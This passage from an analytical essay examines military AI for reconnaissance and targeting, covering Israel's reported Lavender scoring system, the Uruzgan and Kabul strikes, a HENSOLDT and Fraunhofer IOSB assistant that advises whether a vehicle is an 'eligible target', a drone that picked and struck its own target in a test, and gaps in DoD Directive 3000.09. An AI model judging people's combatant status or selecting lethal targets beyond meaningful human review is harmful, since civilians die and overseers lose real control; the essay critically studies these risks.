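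The periscope classifier's designers also infer a vessel's status from its type, treating "training ship" as roughly civilian and "patrol boat" as military. But navies own training ships, and coastguards and fisheries inspectors own patrol boats, so neither type establishes whether a vessel is a military objective.

The useful distinction is therefore between labels that describe appearance and labels that depend on role, conduct or use. Both kinds can apply to people and objects. "Battle tank" describes a type, but a tank in an enemy army's service is a military objective by nature, so little more is needed to establish its legal status. The same is true of a uniformed enemy soldier who is still fighting. "House" and "man with a rifle" can be equally accurate descriptions, but they are little help in deciding whether the house is a military objective or the man is a combatant.

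People differ from objects in two ways. A person can surrender or stop fighting, and regains protection from attack by doing so. Also, most equipment that armies use for fighting has no civilian version, but a person's body doesn't show whether they are a fighter.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's scenario with the armoured vehicle beside a school moves from labelling objects to judging whether they are valid targets without noting the difference. An AI assistant tells the operator that the vehicle is not an "eligible target" and, once the drone has found the wounded soldiers, that there is no valid target. Meanwhile, a second assistant says that a hostile convoy has become a "valid target" after passing certain coordinates, and the operator approves it.

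Under article 52 the armoured vehicle was a military objective throughout. The school affected how much harm an attack would do to civilians and what the force's own rules allowed. The soldiers were protected under article 41 if their wounds were serious enough. "Not a valid target" combines all three matters, so an operator who wants to check the answer has to separate them again. The designers propose storing the rules in a model that also lists human roles such as "military", "civilian" and "wounded". Such a model can apply a rule to a role consistently, but a person or system still has to assign the role, and any mistake in assigning it carries over into the recommendation.

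### Lavender: scoring people as suspected militants

A truck detector labels objects in a picture, whereas Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly scored people on how likely they were to be militants. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people.

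A book that five sources attributed to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. When a war displaces most of the population, civilians also change phones and addresses. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found comparable methods in Israeli military publications but cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible.

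The officers said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it was correct about 90 per cent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists against suspected junior militants. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the army assumed that the groups' military wings had no women. That check could not catch a man whom the software had marked by mistake.

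A random sample of 300 people is a reasonable way to estimate precision, with a margin of error of between three and four percentage points around 90 per cent. If the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. That would be fewer than 0.2 per cent of the population, so a very low false-alarm rate can still put thousands of people on a list.

One larger problem with the 90 per cent figure is that it is unclear what the check measured. +972 Magazine describes it in one passage as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another as accuracy in identifying members of the military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so an affiliated person could be a clerk. Officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had a phone that once belonged to a militant.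 A source who worked with the data team said that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the internal security ministry. If the checkers also counted the marking of such people as correct, the share of marked people whom the army could lawfully attack was lower than 90 per cent, even under a fairly wide definition of membership.

Another problem is that the score threshold for marking someone as a combatant can be lowered. The officer quoted on the 20-second checks said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose a list of 30,000 people is 90 per cent correct, and lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are correctly marked. Precision for the whole list falls only to 86 per cent, although two in five of the added people are there by mistake. An average from the original sample would not reveal the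 higher error rate among the added people.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its response to the Guardian, it denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It calls the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions. The IDF also takes the position that any identified member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target. It does not mention the ICRC's requirement that the member have a combat function.

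The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021 to find missile squad commanders. But the lecturer, like the IDF, stressed that people make the decisions. The two accounts of human checking can both be partly true, because a directive requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that officers under pressure carried one out. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

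Critics have nevertheless reached firm conclusions. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Lavender as a classifier that finds people who match chosen attributes, and says that killing someone solely on the output of a crude version would be reckless and criminal. This last claim is the safest of the three because it is conditional, so it holds whichever side is right about what officers did.

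### Whether the ethical arguments hold

#### Status as a judgement about role and conduct

In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey gives three reasons why robots could not tell combatants from civilians. The robots' sensors were inadequate, the law does not define a civilian in terms a programmer could turn into code, and machines lacked the common sense to interpret a scene. The first and third reasons have weakened as sensors and AI have improved. The second was always weaker than it looks, because a classifier can learn from examples without a written definition.

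Training examples need labels, and the labels for combatant status are earlier human judgements. If those judgements counted civil defence workers as militants, as one source said of Lavender's training data, a classifier that copied them perfectly would repeat the mistake. Better reasoning also cannot replace missing evidence. For example, if a man left an armed group last month and told only his family, even an excellent analyst or machine would have no way to tell that he had left.

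In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman distinguishes hitting a target from choosing the right one. Armed forces describe weapons as accurate when they hit what someone aimed at, even if that person was wrongly chosen. The distinction also applies to detectors, because a bounding box can mark a person's position exactly without being evidence that the person is a fighter.

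#### Graver and irreversible errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong label later but cannot reverse a killing, which is a reason to demand more certainty before judging someone to be a combatant. If a commander considers wrongly killing a civilian to be *k* times as bad as letting a fighter go, attacking makes sense only when the chance that the person is a fighter exceeds *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). This threshold is 90 per cent when *k* is 9 and 99 per cent when *k* is 99. The law sets no such ratio, and passing the threshold would not by itself make an attack lawful. The threshold applies to each person separately, so a list that averages 90 per cent is inadequate even for a commander who accepts that figure, because people near the bottom of the list will fall below it.

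The harm a mistake does depends mostly on how someone uses the label, so the argument doesn't separate people from objects. Mistaking a bus for an army truck can kill 40 people, while wrongly recording a man as a suspected fighter may lead to nothing worse than a second drone flight. Refusing to make any status judgement can also get people killed, because real fighters may be missed.

#### Respect and sorting by profile

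Some philosophers would object even to a system that made very few mistakes. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argues that a person must consider the particular situation before deciding to kill, and that nobody may delegate that authority to an automatic process. Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion in *Robots and Respect* (2016) because, in his view, a relationship between people must survive even when they are enemies.

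One reply is that war has always involved killing by category. A soldier may shoot a uniformed conscript without knowing anything else about him, and a gunner may never see the people the shells hit. If sorting people by type is disrespectful in itself, then most of the lawful conduct of war is objectionable for the same reason as the software.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. A uniform is a public sign with known consequences, and a soldier who wants to surrender can make that known. Someone given a high score by a secret model doesn't know which features count, cannot offer an innocent explanation for them, and may have acquired them by fleeing a bombed house. This is a good reason not to attack someone on the basis of a profile alone, but a much weaker objection to using profiles to decide where an analyst should look next, provided the analyst does examine the evidence.

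The ICRC makes a similar distinction for weapons. According to Outlook India, the ICRC wants binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed to target humans or are unpredictable, and strict limits on all others. States at the treaty talks in Geneva have not agreed to these proposals.

#### Fear, anger and Arkin's reply

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines need only be better than soldiers, not perfect. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain. It feels no fear or anger, and it may be less likely than a stressed person to interpret new information to fit expectations. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants.

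One of the Lavender officers argued similarly that a statistical mechanism deserved more trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The officer added that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, and critics who compare software with an ideal soldier are making the wrong comparison.

Arkin's case is strongest for a soldier at a checkpoint who has two seconds to decide whether a car is a threat. It applies less well to reconnaissance, because the reviewer of a drone's video is usually far from danger and an unarmed drone can keep watching without risking anyone's life. That advantage comes from having nobody on board, so an armed force keeps it even if people judge who is a combatant. The survey is also evidence of deliberate mistreatment more than of mistaken identity. A fair test could show whether software judges status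 more accurately than people, if testers had reliable information about who the people in the test were. Arkin has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can meet the law's standards.

Software's lack of anger also does not restrain the people who set it up. According to the officers, when commanders shouted for more targets, officers lowered a threshold, which put more people on the list even though the software scored them the same way as before.

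#### Someone has to answer for the judgement

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argues that war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow concludes that nobody can be if an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets. The programmer and the commander did not control the choice, and nobody can punish the machine.

With a decision-support system, a named officer approves each target, so the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes does not formally arise. This answers his objection when the officer has enough time and evidence to reject a target. An officer who has 20 seconds and is not required to look at the raw intelligence can be blamed for accepting those conditions, but hardly for failing to notice that someone else now had the phone.

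However, other people decided which examples counted as militants, accepted a sample with one error in ten, and lowered the threshold on a slow day, and those choices can be examined. Each choice affected thousands of status judgements at once and was made by someone with more time to think than the officer at the screen. To hold someone accountable for the results, an army has to record these choices as carefully as the final approval.

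## When an alert starts to shape who is attacked

Critics say the distinction between labelling an object and judging a person's status fails in practice, because a flag can lead to an attack on the people in a truck even if the software only labelled the vehicle "truck". Whether the critics are right depends on how a flag becomes a nomination, which is a proposal that a commander consider attacking a particular person or object.

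### How a flag becomes a nomination

Suppose a drone flags a truck on a road near a small army unit. The reviewer asks for a closer look, and the camera follows the truck instead of searching the rest of the valley. Details now accumulate only about this truck, and almost any vehicle will do something odd if someone watches it for an hour.

The software's label is also the first description of the object. "Truck" leaves open whose truck it is, but if the software outputs "military truck", the reviewer needs a reason to remove "military". The reviewer then writes to headquarters, where an officer who may never open the image summarises the message for the unit. Either message may omit the confidence score, the competing labels and the age of the image.

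By then the truck may be ten minutes from the unit. The commander can ask for another look, but waiting now puts the unit's own soldiers at risk. Even if everyone so far has acted reasonably, nobody has yet established that the unit may lawfully attack the men in the truck. Automation bias explains only part of this, because some of the people involved never see the image they would need to check.

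Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the men are fighters, or odds of 1 to 4. If a report of a rifle is four times as likely when the men are fighters as when they are not, it raises the odds to even, or 50 per cent. If headquarters then repeats that report in its own summary and the commander mistakes it for a second sighting, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

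### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack the team. A few miles to the north, a gunship spotted three vehicles driving towards the village. A Predator crew in Nevada then watched them for about three and a half hours, while image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video. Helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. The official summary, DVIDS's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

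Suspicion directed the camera much as a software flag would, although no software labelled anything. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) examines the transcripts in the official investigation file. Before the Predator arrived, the ground controller directing the aircraft had said that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on getting "enough to engage". The only link between the vehicles and the intercepted messages was that they were in the same area. The Predator crew's task was to find weapons, and when they saw none, they assumed the men were hiding them under their clothes.

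The crews' language also blurred the difference between seeing an object and judging a person's status. The US rules defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. In the transcripts, the crews mostly used the term to mean spotting a weapon. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, criticised this misuse.

*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Derek Gregory's essay for Geographical Imaginations, follows the messages through the same file. Together with Holder's excerpts, it shows how descriptions of the video changed as they passed from the people watching it to the people relying on their accounts.

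| Time | Original report or request | What reached people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34–05:36 | A possible rifle on one man | A headquarters log recorded positive identification of 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons |
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners report one child, then two | The controller heard "two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | Screeners see a man help a child into a vehicle; the drone crew sees a scuffle | The controller heard of the "potential use of human shields" |
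| 05:41–06:30 | The ground commander wants aircraft as a precaution | Helicopter crews understood that troops were already fighting, and reported trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban |
| 07:10 | Screeners think the vehicles are leaving and are too far away to outflank the team | Nothing, because the drone crew did not pass it on |
| 07:38–07:40 | Two possible children | The controller heard "adolescents" in their early teens, then only one |

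As reports were passed along, warnings of danger grew stronger and details that might have prevented an attack grew weaker. The drone crew added the word "possible" to the report of children, while the log recorded that armed groups had been identified. The log entry may also have drawn on other sightings, but it overstated what the video could support.

Few of the people who depended on these descriptions could check them. The ground commander could not see the vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), and the helicopter crews had no access to the Predator's video. A headquarters in Kandahar had the video on a large screen, but for most of the night an inexperienced officer there acknowledged messages without questioning them.

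The time pressure came partly from how requests were worded. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request became an emergency call as it was relayed, so the helicopter crews thought they were going to rescue soldiers under attack. At about 08:20, only about 20 minutes after a military lawyer had started reviewing the case, a colonel at another base telephoned Kandahar and urged officers not to wait until the vehicles reached the team. By then the vehicles had been driving away from Khod for more than an hour, and Holder puts them 21 kilometres from the village when the helicopters fired.

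McHale found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that command posts had failed to analyse the situation properly. He found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

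The screeners were right about the children and the direction of travel, but Holder notes that both they and the drone crew identified two weapons while the passengers were praying, although there were no weapons.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of a classified report by Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the people involved sincerely believed the vehicle they targeted was an imminent threat to US forces at the airport, although neither the vehicle nor anyone in it posed any risk to those forces. They had formed that belief mainly by interpreting intelligence and the movements of the vehicle and its occupants over eight hours.

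The circumstances made a false alarm more likely and increased the fear of missing a real threat. Three days earlier, an attack had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. In a briefing transcript reposted by Military Online (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, head of US Central Command, said that commanders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in the 36 hours before the strike. They also believed that planners from the local branch of Islamic State were using a particular compound. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a strike cell in Qatar then made a series of assumptions over the eight hours.

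Said found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before launch.

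Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about drone operations in general. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that the strike raises profound questions about the programme's basic methods. Said's warning is reasonable in one respect, since one strike in an emergency can't show how often such mistakes happen. But similar failures had occurred in open country at Uruzgan 11 years earlier, so the pressure in Kabul does not fully explain the mistake.

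### What these human errors imply for machine labels

Both strikes are poor evidence about the accuracy of software, because people made the identifications. Investigators also learned an unusual amount about both strikes, and Holder acknowledges that no comparable public record exists for checking how typical Uruzgan was. The Predator crew watched the vehicles for hours and became more convinced of its mistake, which weakens the common argument that going back to watching the whole feed would solve the problem with alert-driven review.

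A machine's label would have passed through the same chain of people. A desire for a strike would not have influenced the detector's output, so it might have kept labelling a child as a child despite the crew's objections. The crew could still have ignored the label, as they ignored trained analysts, and a low confidence score would have given them an excuse. The detector might also have reported the same nonexistent rifles with a high confidence score, which could have made the error harder to challenge.

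The choice of labels also matters. Holder argues that people at Uruzgan were looking for whatever would satisfy the rules of engagement, chiefly weapons, adult men and threatening movement, and never seriously asked whether the passengers were insurgents. A detector with labels for only those things would have the same gap. It could find a rifle but would have no label for families travelling together for safety, as these passengers were.

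The critics are therefore right that a description can influence an attack before anyone openly judges status, but that does not mean describing and judging are the same. Readers of the Uruzgan messages can find where "children" became "possible children", and where a sighting of a rifle became an identification of an armed group. Treating sensing and targeting as one activity would make such changes harder to notice, because nobody would expect to have to justify them.

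### A reconnaissance assistant that approves targets

The line between reconnaissance and shaping who is attacked can disappear within a single product. This happens in a white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, in a scenario involving an armoured vehicle beside a school. Its designers present it as an example of responsible design. The operator talks to an AI assistant through a chat window. At first the assistant only reports the vehicle and tracks it on a map, which is reconnaissance.

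Then the operator asks whether the vehicle is an "eligible target", and the assistant checks the force's procedures and answers no. The answer is cautious, but the assistant has gone from describing a vehicle to advising whether to attack it, in the same window and conversational style. An operator who has just seen it detect the vehicle correctly may trust the advice as much as the detection, although the advice depends on rules and surroundings that the detector was never trained to judge.

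The second assistant goes further by predicting where an attack on the hostile convoy would not harm civilians or protected buildings, then labels the convoy a valid target once it gets there. The operator "verifies this and approves the target", but the white paper doesn't describe what the operator checks. It matters a great deal whether the operator looks at the convoy again or only confirms that it has crossed a line on the map.

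The designers suggest that a language model could retrieve the relevant rules and use them to write its answers, but they warn that outdated or incorrect documents could lead to inappropriate suggestions. Even with a perfect image of the convoy, the assistant could give a wrong answer if it relied on last month's rules. It should at least show the detection, the rule it applied and its conclusion separately, so that the operator can reject one without doubting the others.

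### Perception software that reports or attacks

Finding, classifying and ranking objects is useful both for informing an analyst and for guiding a weapon. In January 2026, a small drone in BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had set the mission's limits and started the system, and a pilot with a working connection stood by but did not intervene.

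The AI came from Scaleout, which had also demonstrated software for reporting detections after a lost connection. This shows that one supplier can offer similar perception software for reporting and for attack, although the two demonstrations may have used different models. The two uses differ in what happens after the ranking. The ALMA test is weak evidence of reliability because accounts of it describe a single attack on a prepared range and give no error rate. BAE Systems Bofors' release about the event does not mention the strike.

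A Russian drone may have used a narrower form of autonomy in a strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. According to Outlook India, a New York Times investigation reported that people directed the drone to the station and software then chose the exact target, believed to be propane tanks. The assessment came from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage and found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition.

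Russia has not publicly confirmed this account, and Ukrainian officials have an obvious interest in the matter. Wreckage can be better evidence of what a drone was able to do than of what it did on its last flight. The onboard computer alone is weak evidence, since reconnaissance drones also need one to do their own object recognition.

Writing in Salon, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame describes a strike in which people selected a gas station as the target area and software picked the aim point. The software may have recognised a propane tank correctly, but that would not establish that the station was a military objective. If this account is right, people made the most important judgement, and describing the strike simply as a machine choosing its victims would shift attention away from whoever sent the drone there.

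### Whether targeting software is part of the weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that some software should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Bondar and Mande point out that software can do this by combining sensor feeds, choosing a target and sending a drone to attack it. If officials apply the definition only to the drone, the safeguards don't cover the software that makes the decision.

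This argument is convincing for software that can order an attack by itself, but the paper is less clear about software that recommends one. Its formal definition covers only systems that select and engage targets without an operator, so it would exclude a list like Lavender's if an officer approved each name. Elsewhere, the paper extends the rules to any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, this wording might include the detector that first flagged a truck, even when several people examined the case before anyone fired.

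The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo starts from purpose instead. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB summarise Taddeo's division of military AI into three categories:

- Support and sustainment, such as administration, distributing resources and protecting communications
- Adversarial but non-kinetic uses, such as cyber operations with non-lethal aims
- Adversarial and kinetic uses, which involve physical force and include helping to identify targets

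This scheme classifies reconnaissance software by how its output is used. A detector that counts trucks to plan road repairs has a support role, but it becomes part of a kinetic use when its output helps someone choose a truck to attack. The scheme describes a flag's changing role better than the CSIS definition does, because the purpose can change while the code stays the same.

A purpose test can fail because nobody notices that a system's purpose has changed. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that data, algorithms and categories move between civil and military uses. Longo wants designers to build in limits on a system's purpose from the start. For a reconnaissance drone, one practical trigger for a new review would be a change in who receives its flags. If they start going to the staff who nominate targets, the armed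 force should test and approve the system again for that use.

The white paper shows why this is needed. It takes some of its principles from a paper in which Taddeo dealt only with the first two categories and left kinetic uses for later work. The white paper applies those principles to all three of its scenarios, including the one in which an operator approves a target. It adds a principle of proportionality, which helps, but it does not explain why principles developed for less dangerous uses should be enough for this one.

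### Safeguards between sensing and attack

A restricted set of labels is the easiest safeguard to build. If software can output "person", "truck" or "long object in hand" but has no label for "hostile", it cannot present a judgement about someone's status as a detection. After Uruzgan, McChrystal approved training with standard terminology, and Gregory notes that US Army guidance now warns that "flanking" can imply a hostile intent that isn't there. But neutral labels control only the first description. In Uruzgan, the screeners used the word "child", and other people changed it. The original label and image should therefore stay attached to every later message, so that any change to the description is visible.

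Separating the people who review images from those who decide on attacks should make the reviews less biased toward a desired result. One analyst told McHale that the drone crew's desire to attack interfered with its assessments. The screeners were already separate, working in a different state from the crew, but they could not speak directly to the controller, and the crew could withhold or soften what they said. Reviewers need a way to reach the commander without going through the attacking crew, and the authority to require another look while time allows.

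Even separate reviewers have their own interests. Los Angeles Times (2011) reports that US Army Special Operations Command worried that civilian contractors might avoid definite calls for fear of liability. McHale rejected this as an explanation for Uruzgan and found nothing the screeners did or failed to do that had negatively influenced the attack. The Kabul inquiry recommended better shared awareness of the whole mission. This would help a warning reach the right person, but it could also spread a mistaken first impression to reviewers before they have formed their own view. It would be better for reviewers to describe the image before they receive the wider intelligence.

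Labels for protected people and sites have the advantage that a false alarm usually causes only a delay. The rule model that HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB propose could include adolescents, schools and hospitals as well as the wounded. Such labels are most useful for stopping an attack, and become dangerous if people treat the absence of a label as clearance. Suppose there is an even chance that children are in a compound. If they are there, the software flags them 70 per cent of the time and otherwise misses them because they are indoors or hidden. Even if the software never raises a false alarm, there is still a 23 per cent chance that children are there when it flags nothing.

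People can also treat a protective label as evidence of guilt. When the screeners at Uruzgan reported a child helping men load a vehicle, the drone pilot remarked that this made the child guilty. A system could guard against this by requiring a separate, written reason before anyone overrides a protective label, and sending that reason to the commander with the original image.

Records can show who concluded what. But the white paper's software logs clicks, which prove only that an officer dismissed a warning, not that the officer understood it. Longo similarly cautions that logs and reviews may demonstrate only nominal control. A more useful record would list each claim, the image behind it, the person or model version that made it, and every later change.

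The file on Uruzgan is detailed enough for outsiders to reconstruct much of this, and Holder recommends that states release similar records, including from operations that seemed to go well. The Kabul report remains classified, so outsiders can read its conclusions but not test them. Publication helps only after an attack; to prevent a mistaken one, the history of a description has to be on the commander's screen before the decision. Seeing "child" at 05:36, "possible child" at 05:38 and "adolescent" at 07:39 listed together would have given the commander at Khod a reason to ask who had changed the word and what they had seen.

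## Which rules cover sensing and which begin with the use of force

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons requires realistic tests, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and further testing after software changes. People who review what a drone flags would benefit from all three. But the policy covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed drone that detects people and reports them, even if another aircraft attacks those people an hour later.

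### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, autonomous systems select and engage targets by themselves. Semi-autonomous systems are intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. They may still find, track and identify potential targets and cue them to the operator, as long as the operator decides which to attack.

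The directive excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not a person operates them remotely. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), does not contain this second exclusion. The policy can therefore cover a detector on one aircraft but not the same detector on another.

| Drone | Category | Do the testing and display rules apply? | Is senior approval necessary? |
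|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed; software flags trucks for a reviewer | Outside the directive | No | No |
| Armed; the same software flags trucks and an operator selects one to attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Armed; software selects and attacks a truck by itself | Autonomous weapon | Yes | Usually, before formal development and again before fielding |

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the senior approvals. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the requirement for urgent military need.

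Excluding unarmed aircraft makes sense in a policy meant to prevent unintended attacks, because they cannot carry one out, but it serves the people who rely on the detector less well. The armed drone's display must give clear feedback on the system's status, which should include a dropped link. The directive does not require this for the unarmed drone, although an officer who mistakes a dropped link for an empty sea is equally misinformed whether or not the drone is armed.

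The directive's categories are harder to apply to software that recommends targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders belongs. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which suggests that it does not cover such software when it runs separately at a headquarters. CSIS has proposed counting some targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring part of it under the directive.

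Old reconnaissance reports can also make it unclear what an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of armed drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of about 300 square kilometres, and the swarm might find a tank that nobody had selected.

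### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive explicitly required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. That sentence is missing from the 2023 text. Garamone (2023) nevertheless reported in an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy was unchanged.

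That description is broadly fair. Under the 2023 text, a weapon intended to choose its own targets when its link fails would be autonomous and would normally need senior approval. The 2012 rule had a similar effect, because a design that broke it also had to go to senior officials and was not banned outright. The 2023 text also requires designers to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures, including those caused by degraded communications and jamming. But it dropped a plain requirement that testers could check by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon attacked anything new.

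Neither version restricts an unarmed reconnaissance drone that has lost contact, so the drone may keep searching, labeling objects and storing its flags. But an operator cannot have selected a target that the drone first detected during the outage, so a flag from that period needs review before anyone treats the object as an approved target.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. No new text had come to light by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence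 committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but that notice would not necessarily be public.

The memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires the technology to be reliable and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later that the 90-day deadline left little time to analyse the risks. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. The question about recommendations bears on reconnaissance because a directive limited to weapon systems may not cover the software that makes the recommendations.

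The memorandum also orders a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. This policy could matter more for unarmed drones because the memorandum does not limit it to weapons. The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

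### The House proposal on AI that influences attacks

The House Armed Services Committee proposed a broader change in its version of the 2027 defence bill. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a provision would require guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The provision lists operational planning, target development, recommendations to attack and weaponeering (choosing a suitable weapon for a target). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and pointed to the Pentagon's heavy use of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

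The provision could cover some systems that only flag, such as a drone whose flags regularly go to staff who nominate targets. But the word "intended" leaves a gap for software that a force buys for another purpose and only later uses for targeting.

Clark argues that ordinary planning has built-in checks because many specialists take part, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Those checks failed at Uruzgan, but investigators could still find where the descriptions had changed. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as AI improves. His concern justifies reviewing the guidelines regularly, but it is a weak argument against having them.

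In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the provision on targeting software would be in the final bill. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported action in the other chamber, the Senate, and both chambers must agree on one text before it can become law. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for a new autonomous warfare command in the same bill looked doubtful, which suggests that lawmakers were still settling the bill's contents.

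### What already binds reconnaissance

#### The duty to verify a target

The law of war applies earlier in the sensing process than Directive 3000.09 does. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target. States widely accept these duties, like the duty of distinction, as customary law.

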